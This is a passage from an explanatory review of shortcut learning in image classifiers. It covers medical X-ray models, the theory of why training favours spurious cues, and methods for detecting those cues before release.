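They used the program to test four publicly available research models that each predict many diseases. Starting from an X-ray with no findings, they added one disease and recorded how far the model's prediction for each of the others rose in rank. Adding a lung mass, for example, should hardly change a correct model's prediction for hernia. In all four models, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. The effect was smallest in Ark+, where adding a lung mass still raised the predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentage points in rank. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for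 every illness.

Some of these reactions may have been correct, because the editor often added more than the text specified. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images meant to show some other disease, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A model that predicted an enlarged heart where the radiologists saw one was right. This explanation fits the results for hernias less well.

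Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on the NIH images and edited copies of them. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images. Both models were evaluated on NIH test images and on PadChest, which was not used to train either model.

| Disease | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
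|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The new model also reacted much less to unrelated diseases, but apart from hernia, its gains at the Spanish hospital are small, and removing shortcuts may not be the only reason for them. The image generator had learned from a large collection at a Boston hospital, so the edited copies brought in information the older model never had. Despite its shortcuts, Ark+, which had trained on far more real images, beat the new model on PadChest for every disease except hernia.

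Training on edited images also created a new cue. Each edited image was meant to contain only one added disease, so the model learned that one disease makes the others less likely, and it tended to miss a second disease in the same chest. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases at once. The editor is also limited as a test because it can only add what someone thinks to describe in words. It could expose a network that reacts to a lung mass, but not one that relies on an unidentified difference in the X-rays of people who avoid beer.

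## Why training favours shortcuts, and what that predicts

Most images in the earlier sections contained both the intended cue and the shortcut. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to explain why training favours one usable cue over another. The basic effect appears even in a classifier with two weights.

### Two cues and two weights

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and describe each image by two numbers. The first, the core cue, equals y. The second, the shortcut, equals 5y, so it is equally reliable but five times as large. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Multiplying the score by y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. An SVM looks for the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1:

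minimise w₁² + w₂² subject to w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1

The squared weights add up to 1 for (1, 0), which uses only the core cue, and to 0.04 for (0, 1/5), which uses only the shortcut. The best solution is (1, 5)/26, whose squares add up to just under 0.04. The shortcut supplies 25/26 of its score. On an image where the shortcut reverses, the margin is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, so the classifier gets every such image wrong. An i.i.d. test contains no such images, so the classifier scores 100% on it.

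Now suppose the shortcut points the wrong way in 5% of the training images. These images add the condition w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are (1, 0), so the exact solution ignores the shortcut.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, takes many steps to classify the exceptions correctly. It starts with weights near zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. From zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times its cue, which is 1 for the core cue and 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5 for the shortcut. Each weight is then multiplied by the size of its cue, 1 or 5, so after one step the shortcut counts 22.5 times as much as the core cue in the score, and the classifier gets all the exceptions wrong. With the logistic loss and a step size of 0.1, it needs more than 200 steps to get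 them right. Similarly, the Waterbirds network did far worse on its worst group after one pass through the data than at the end of training.

The same arithmetic applies to a linear classifier on HOG or SIFT features, because it doesn't depend on where the two numbers come from. If the shortcut consists of 25 entries that each equal y, instead of one large number, the smallest-norm solution still gives it 25/26 of the score. Water along the bottom of a photograph can affect many entries of a Fisher vector in this way.

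The size of a cue matters less when the classes overlap, meaning that no set of weights classifies every training image correctly. Without a penalty on large weights, the logistic loss then has one best solution, and making a cue five times as large only divides its best weight by five. But the Fisher vector system that relied on water had far more features per image than training images. Some set of weights can nearly always fit all the images in that case, and the penalty on large weights helps determine which set the SVM learns.

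*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses linear regression, including versions that penalise large weights. It proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious cue and error on data from the same source as the training data. Relying on the cue can therefore improve the score developers use to choose a model.

### Simplicity bias

A cue can also be easy to learn because a simple boundary separates the classes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in that boundary. For their simplest cue, one class has positive values and the other negative, so one cut separates them. For a complex cue, the classes alternate in five or seven blocks along the range of values, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

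In one dataset, each example had one simple cue and 49 complex ones, and every cue predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of a cue among the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex cues at once did not change their answers. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

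The researchers found the same with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit 0 always appeared with a car and the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, relied entirely on the digit, even though GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

More surprisingly, the networks used only the simple cue even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, that cue allowed at most 95% accuracy while each complex cue allowed 100%, yet the networks scored about 95% on an i.i.d. test. Neither adversarial training nor averaging several networks made them use the complex cues.

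Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious cues in real images are often simple, which would explain why networks rely on them so heavily, but their datasets don't test that. Real spurious cues also tend to appear in only some images of a class, as the copyright tag did in the horse pictures. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that when simple cues identified only certain subgroups, complex features kept some of their predictive power. It compares the networks to a decision tree with several levels rather than one.

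Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that when a single direction in the data separates the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on that direction. They also found some evidence from more natural images, where models trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, depended on only a few directions in their input. This shows that the models used little of the available information, but it doesn't show that the part they used was spurious.

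### Gradient starvation

Why doesn't a network learn the simple cue first and the complex one afterwards? Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this to the cross-entropy loss, with which most classifiers train. For two classes and an image with margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the image's influence on the next step is proportional to

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

This value is 0.5 at a margin of 0, but falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, once the shortcut alone has raised the margin to 5. The image still contains the core cue but now has hardly any influence on the weights. Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The researchers proved that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked.

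The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs. The researchers changed the pictures so that light intensity correlated with the class, deliberately creating the kind of confound in the tank story. The network learned the light intensity and failed to learn whiskers or the outlines of the animals, although these were still in the pictures.

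Pezeshki and colleagues tested their explanation on coloured digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a rule based on shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test.

Spectral decoupling replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. This discourages the network from using colour alone to keep increasing the margin, so the shapes of the digits keep some influence. With this change, accuracy rose to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The network still learned the colours. On coloured images without digits, it followed the misleading colour and scored 9.4%, the same as the network trained with the usual penalty, but it was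 less confident, so a visible digit could outweigh the colour.

This is good evidence that starvation contributes to the problem, but weaker evidence for the remedy. The researchers used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, and a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut would have no such test to use.

### Predictivity and availability

Predicting which cue a network will use requires measuring how easy each cue is before training. Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) did this with untrained networks, whose weights were still random. They generated 100,000 pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and fitted a linear classifier to the networks' upper layers. The classifier recognised colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of the properties always agreed. The trained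 networks represented colour most clearly, then shape, then texture, the same order as before training.

Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining an untrained network to predict which features a model might use, which takes little compute. But their ranking of features puts shape ahead of texture, while AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet favoured texture in cue-conflict tests. How easy a cue is depends on the images as well as the network, so the check needs images like those in the real training set.

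In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the pictures with 32-bit strings and measured which cue the networks used, not just which one they represented. Half of each string carried an easy cue that a single layer can read, and the other half carried a hard cue that requires several layers. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, but the networks preferred the easy cue even when it was right only 80% of the time.

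Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two properties involved. Predictivity is how often a cue alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. They generated examples with two cues, each of which they could make more available by multiplying it by a constant. They then measured

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the best possible classifier's reliance on it

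Subtracting the second term matters because some use of a less reliable cue can be correct. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on a more predictive core cue. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models were nearly unbiased, as expected from the argument about overlapping classes, since the classes overlapped in these data.

They derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Such a network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ, where a is the constant that multiplies the cue and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, relative to the spread within the class. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.282, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.036. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue's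 constant is more than 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24, times the other's.

The rule is more useful as a guide to direction than as an exact threshold, because its proof replaces the network's behaviour with a simpler formula and assumes that examples vary little within each class. That assumption fits poorly with cues that are wrong 10% or 15% of the time.

In image experiments, the researchers varied each cue's availability by changing the size of the object that carried it. A ResNet-18 classified images of a circle and a square, whose colours were the two cues, and it relied more on the larger object's colour even when that colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. The background's large area may therefore be one reason networks use it.

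However, the area a feature covers can't be the whole explanation. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 training picture, using the same position and colour for every picture of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures classified 15.56% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. The changed pixel is small, but its position and colour are constant within a class, whereas those of a cat vary from picture to picture.

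An engineered feature that ignores colour prevents the classifier from using colour as a shortcut. But a designer who doesn't suspect that water could be a shortcut has no reason to choose a feature that hides it.

### Larger models

A network with more parameters can memorise more exceptions to a shortcut. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes models rely more on shortcuts. They trained models of different sizes to recognise hair colour in celebrity photos and bird type in Waterbirds, and weighted the images so that each group counted equally.

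On the celebrity pictures, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, and the largest ones more than 60%. The large networks classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, but failed on new images of blond men. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit every training image. Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large one.

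Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of images a model has to memorise. For example, a shortcut might fail on 50 of 1,000 training images, while the core cue is noisy and misleads on 150. A large model can fit all the images either way, but using the shortcut leaves only 50 to memorise. In a linear model, memorising an image takes extra weight, so training that favours small weights also favours the shortcut. The researchers proved that under suitable conditions the resulting classifier does worse than guessing on its worst group.

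A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when the core cue has no noise. In the two-weight example, a single weight on the core cue could fit every image, so the exceptions removed the shortcut from the exact solution. In real images the core cue is spread over many numbers, and fitting more images with it takes larger weights. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) measured this growth on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and proved that the maximum-margin classifier must keep a substantial weight on the shortcut if the exceptions are few and can be fitted with small enough weights.

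This account suggests that discarding data from the larger groups might help. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the celebrity pictures, but the worst-group error of a large network fell to 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the small network trained on all the pictures.

The harm from greater model size depends on the model being able to memorise the exceptions in a fixed training set, so larger models don't always take more shortcuts. In ordinary training without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every size. In the CounterAnimal tests, a large CLIP model lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on unusual backgrounds than a small one.

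### When only the random seed differs

The data and the training method do not fully determine which cues a network uses, so training it twice can give different weaknesses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on the usual test, at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but differed much more on stress tests, which use images changed in some specific way.

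D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on an i.i.d. test. They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves the i.i.d. score, as surgical ink can, because then every well-trained model should rely on it. When the procedure is underspecified, a model without the fault could score just as well, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

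Linear models on features that people chose have the same problem. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur in groups that nearly always appear together, so each model used a different representative of each group. The models did about equally well on new British participants but varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so a model's performance on British participants was a poor predictor of its performance on the others.

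These findings limit the theories of simplicity and availability without contradicting them. Shah and colleagues made one cue much simpler than the others, and every network relied on it. When several cues are about equally easy, small random differences in training may determine which one a network uses. Hermann and Lampinen offer some support for this, since networks trained on easy features had more similar internal representations from run to run than networks trained on hard ones. None of these studies measured how close in difficulty two cues must be before the random seed determines which one is used.

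### Forecasts and their limits

Recent work has tested whether the theories can also predict when more data will help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a rule and a list of corrections, so its length is

bits for the rule + bits for the labels, given the rule

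In an invented example, a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of images, while a core rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Recording the shortcut's errors takes about 0.286 bits per image, so the core rule gives the shorter total description only above about 3,400 images (980/0.286). If the shortcut is never wrong in training, its description stays shorter however many images there are. This may partly explain why more pictures from the same camera sites helped so little at new ones.

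The theory also predicts the opposite effect. If the unreliable cue is the complicated one, a small dataset can protect against it, because the cue doesn't yet improve predictions enough to justify its complexity. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one cue to the next in the order the theory predicted. Applying the theory elsewhere requires estimating how complex each cue is for a network, which is hard for a cue like fur.

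Availability is also hard to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose when the shortcut became more predictive, so availability and predictiveness are hard to separate in practice. On Waterbirds, the large group of landbirds on land acted as a second shortcut, and the measure could miss whichever shortcut the network learned later. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions of a simple feature and notes that availability is hard to define uniquely. It avoids the problem by using artificial tasks whose difficulty is set by the number of bits a rule depends on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that "shortcut" has no agreed formal definition either, and argues that one can define a shortcut only by comparing features.

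The theories still give useful forecasts for two known cues. A developer who suspects that ink is correlated with melanoma can label some pictures for ink, count how often its presence matches the diagnosis, and test how easily it can be detected from an untrained network's features. If ink is nearly as predictive as the mole and much easier to detect, the network will probably use it. The forecast is less certain when neither cue has a clear advantage, or when there are more than two cues.

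All these methods start from a cue that somebody has already named, so researchers can't use them to list the cues in a dataset that nobody has examined. No theory of simplicity would have led the researchers who padded the aeroplane pictures to check the copied strips of sky, and none can identify what in a knee X-ray correlates with avoiding beer.

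## What tests before release can find

Once someone has named a cue, such as surgical ink or a hospital tag, a developer can test before release whether a network relies on it. Finding a cue that nobody has thought of is much harder. Researchers have measured how hard by planting cues and counting how often a method or a person found them.

### Testing for a suspected cue

The most direct test is to add the cue to images and count how many of the network's answers change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag pasted onto every training image of a child before puberty. They then pasted the tag onto untagged images that the network had assigned to other age groups, and recorded the share that the network now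 classified as "pre-puberty". They counted a network as reliant on the tag if the share was above 0.85, and as not reliant if it was below 0.1.

This test needs only the finished network and a way to edit the picture. But nobody can paste an age or a race onto an X-ray. For such attributes, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, change the network instead of the image. Their method, called ShorT, works as follows when the attribute is age:

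1. Train a network whose features feed two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age.
2. Multiply the age output's influence on the features by a constant. A positive constant makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one makes them carry less.
3. Repeat this for 25 constants, with five random seeds each, to get 125 networks.
4. Freeze each network's features and measure how accurately a linear model can predict age from them.
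5. Measure how strongly each network's error rates on the disease vary with age, and check whether networks that carry more information about age are also more uneven.

Brown and colleagues tried ShorT on the NIH chest X-rays, with networks that detect pleural effusion. They also dropped some images to make one training set with a larger age gap between sick and healthy patients and another with almost none. In the table, a positive correlation means more information about age went with more uneven errors. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no link. The last row comes from a separate network for skin conditions.

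| Task and training images | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original images | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger age gap | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | close to 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The three effusion rows show the results a working test should produce. They also confirm that a network's encoding an attribute doesn't prove that the network uses it. Among networks whose features predicted age about equally well, to within roughly nine years, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on the balanced images and by 47% for those trained on the biased images.

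The acne network's errors varied with age far more than the effusion network's did, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main reason. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training set may contain too few of them. However, the acne correlation of 0.18 is only slightly smaller than the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The two results fall on either side of the usual 5% significance threshold, so ShorT provides only weak evidence that the acne network had no shortcut.

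ShorT also partly answered a question that Gichoya and colleagues had left open, whether networks that diagnose disease use a patient's race. Among networks trained to detect an enlarged heart, those with more information about race tended to have more uneven errors (correlation 0.47). Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

The method requires recording the attribute for every patient and training 125 networks, so a hospital that buys a finished product can't use it. It also tests the training procedure rather than a particular network, and it detects a shortcut without measuring how much harm the shortcut does. Where an edit test is possible, it takes less work and gives more information about the product itself.

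Neither test shows where in the image a network finds the attribute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that tries to do this. It compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on images in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated, and one trained to recognise the attribute. For each image, the method ranks the squares of a grid by relevance in each heatmap. It then removes from the first and third rankings whatever the second predicts, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means that the tested network and the attribute network use the same parts of the image, beyond what the task requires. Finally, the method sorts the images into groups with similar patterns.

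Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including Waterbirds and chest X-rays, with strong correlations built into the training images. When they ranked new images by the error rates of their groups, the top fifth contained well over a fifth of all errors. Of the ten most typical pictures in one group of celebrity photographs, nine showed men and eight showed blond hair. The network got the hair colour wrong in nine of the ten.

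The method can't find an unsuspected attribute, because the second and third networks both need labels for it. A developer with those labels could compute the error rate for blond men directly. The method adds the shortcut's location in the image, but the evidence for that location is mixed. When the researchers covered the regions identified as shortcuts, the gap between the best and worst subgroups narrowed on some datasets and widened on others.

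### Blind tests of explanations

In the experiment with wolves and huskies, nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanations. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether explanations help people find a cue they don't already suspect. They planted three kinds of cue: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. In addition to bone-age images, they used knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds.

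One study examined three types of explanation. The first was heatmaps, produced by four methods. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept the user defined in advance. The third ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

When a picture contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. Unfortunately, they often did so even for networks that ignored it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for dog photographs with a tag:

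| Heatmap method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the network that did not rely on the shortcut appeared slightly more reliant on it than the network that did. The two networks were easier to tell apart for bone age, where the reliant network scored between 0.65 and 0.81 and the other between 0.46 and 0.61. Every heatmap method performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

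They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with one type of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

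| Explanation shown | Not warned, sound network | Not warned, reliant network | Warned, sound network | Warned, reliant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV tended to reject the faulty network. Among participants who had received no warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is a neutral rating, and a team that feels neutral may well release the product. The medians are also coarse. Warned participants who saw no explanation preferred the faulty network to the sound one, which is presumably noise.

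*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation in this setting. The original data give this view some support. On bone-age images without a tag, heatmaps from the reliant and the sound network had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb classes as weak. But a developer normally has one network and no sound one to compare it with, and seeing that two heatmaps differ is far from enough to identify a tag as the cause.

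### Searching for groups of errors

Another approach starts from the network's mistakes. If a bird detector has learned that birds go with sky, it will raise false alarms on empty skies, and a program might notice what these images have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built such a program. It first converts each image into a list of features with a model like CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. It then fits a set of overlapping groups to the images. For group j, an image's fit is

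P(j) × P(features | j) × P(true label | j)^γ × P(network's answer | j)^γ

The second factor is higher for groups of images that look alike, and the last two are higher for groups in which the network makes the same kind of error. The constant γ sets the balance between similar appearance and similar errors. Finally, the program averages the features of each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the phrase closest to the result. For the false alarms above, the phrase might be "sky".

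Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino and earlier methods on 1,235 cases made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a subgroup on which the model did badly, because its members were rare, had many wrong labels, or lacked a correlation that held elsewhere in the data. Some models were trained networks, and others were simulations that made errors at chosen rates. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs with a correlated cue, Domino ranked the subgroup's correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 41% of cases, and in the top ten in 55%.

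Those figures are impressive for a program that is given no hint, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the subgroups. For correlated cues in photographs, the cases most relevant to shortcuts, simply sorting images by their true label and the network's prediction worked better than Domino's grouping step. This makes sense because a shortcut tends to produce one kind of error per class. A developer without special software could therefore learn a good deal by looking through the false alarms and the misses separately.

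Either way, a shortcut can be found only if the network makes errors on the labelled images. The planted correlations had strengths between 0.2 and 0.8, so those images contained plenty of exceptions. If every picture of a bird had sky in it and no other picture did, a network that recognised only sky would make no mistakes, and there would be nothing to group. A group of errors may also have a cause other than a shortcut, such as bad labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give people a false sense of security.

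### Searching every class in ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for cues without relying on errors. A network's score for class k is a sum of products, each a feature in the last layer times its weight for that class:

score for class k = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

With 2,048 features, there are too many products to inspect one by one, so Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main ways these products vary among the training images of the class. They rewrote the score as a constant plus one contribution per component. Among hummingbird pictures, for instance, one component separated those with a feeder from those without.

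For each class, the program selects ten components. For each component, it starts from a plain grey image and changes the pixels to raise the component's contribution, much as Google's engineers did when they produced pictures of dumbbells with arms attached. This works only with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, since an ordinary one would produce meaningless noise. A person then looks at the resulting picture, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps for all of them. If the pictures consistently show something other than the object, and the heatmaps mainly highlight that other thing, the person marks the component as spurious.

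One machine learning researcher checked all 1,000 classes this way in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class. A second person reviewed the findings and removed those they disagreed with. That left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The features included bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

They checked the findings on real photographs. They selected images that contained the cue but not the object from another collection of nine million images and from Flickr searches. Four networks, three of them trained in the ordinary way, classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, even when bees sat on the feeder and although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This mistake barely lowers accuracy on the usual test set, because that set contains few feeders without hummingbirds.

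For 100 of the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 photographs of each cue without the class object. They computed an AUC for how well a network's confidence in the class separates real examples of the class from these photographs. A network that ignored the cues would score close to 1.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | 57.4% | 0.630 |
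| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| The same design, first trained on about 21,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G, first trained on a larger mixture of images | 89.8% | 0.919 |

Training on more classes plausibly helped because some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are classes of their own in the larger set. The first network's low score is partly due to how the researchers chose the photographs. They used that network to rank them and kept only those that fooled at least two of four networks. But the cues clearly affect other networks too.

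Once the search has found a cue, the repair is to set the component's contribution to zero whenever it is positive. This raised the first network's AUC to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. The best networks changed much less, and EVA-G's AUC rose only to 0.925.

Of the searches for unsuspected cues, this one finds the most for the human time it takes. But nobody knows how many spurious cues ImageNet contains, so nobody can say what share the 322 represent. An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, used looser criteria and reported 630 features in 357 classes, yet it missed the feeders, the graffiti and the eucalyptus. A third search would probably find more. The procedure also depends on a person recognizing at a glance that a cue, such as a feeder, isn't part of the bird. A radiologist could do the same for a chest drain, but not for whatever features of a knee X-ray correlate with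 avoiding beer.

### Few images and a strong cue

ImageNet has more than a million training photographs. Medical researchers often have about a thousand images, and the cue may agree with the label in almost all of them. Delzer and Bender compared methods under these conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026). For most of their datasets, they used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which developers use to choose settings. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the images. The exceptions, comparable to waterbirds on land, formed two groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images.

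A network that used only the cue would get 196 of the 200 validation images right. Scoring the exceptions separately doesn't help much when there are only two per group. If one network gets 80% of such exceptions right in the long run and another gets 50%, they will tie on two images a third of the time, and the worse network will score higher 11% of the time. Delzer and Bender found that choosing among corrected networks was unreliable with so few exceptions, which makes it hard to use any of the methods in practice.

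Detecting the cue was also difficult. Several corrections require labels showing which images contain the cue. The researchers tried to get these labels by grouping heatmaps with SpRAy, but this worked poorly for complicated cues and very small groups. A person's sex is a complicated cue because it shows in many parts of a face at once, unlike a watermark in the corner of an image.

The corrections based on explanations generally beat the two that weren't, group DRO and deep feature reweighting. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group. If the developer draws those images from the training set and the smallest of four groups has 8, the developer has only 32 images for retraining.

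The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). For each image, a generator makes a small, realistic change that flips the network's answer. A teacher then decides whether the true class has changed. For example, if the change only darkens a watermark and the face still isn't smiling, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the edited image is added to the training set as a counterexample to the watermark shortcut. The network is then retrained, and the cycle can repeat.

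CFKD can also find cues that nobody has named beforehand, because its edits show what the network responds to. In practice, the teacher would be a doctor who judges an edited version of every training image in every round. Large-scale experiments can use an unbiased network as the teacher instead, but a developer who already had such a network wouldn't need CFKD. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, so a comparison by an unconnected group would carry more weight.

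One of the datasets, 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, has a naturally occurring shortcut. The network should classify each follicle as resting or growing by its number of cell layers, but growing follicles are also usually larger. A rule based only on size would classify 82% of the follicles correctly, so a developer who saw a network reach that accuracy might conclude that it had begun to learn about cell layers.

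### Tests at other hospitals

Manufacturers have mostly published simpler evidence. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) read the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2020. For 126, the evidence came only from retrospective studies, which use data collected beforehand. For 93, the summary reported no evaluation at more than one site. Companies may have run unpublished tests, but a hospital can't consider those when choosing a product.

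Testing at more sites, known as external validation, would expose many shortcuts. A network that recognises the hospital, as in the pneumonia experiments, gains nothing from doing so when all the test patients come from one new hospital. A major advantage of external validation is that nobody has to suspect a particular cue beforehand, but it can reveal a cue only if the cue's link with the disease differs between the old and new sites.

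Chest drains are a cue that all hospitals share. Suppose that at every hospital, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain in the X-ray and 10% of other patients do. A network that recognises only drains then has an AUC of

(1 + 0.80 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.85

at the first hospital, and 0.85 again at the tenth. The agreement between sites would look like proof that the network had learned the disease.

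A classifier that relied only on chest drains would have an AUC of 0.5 among patients without them. Data from one hospital are enough to show this, but only if someone there has thought to label the drains.
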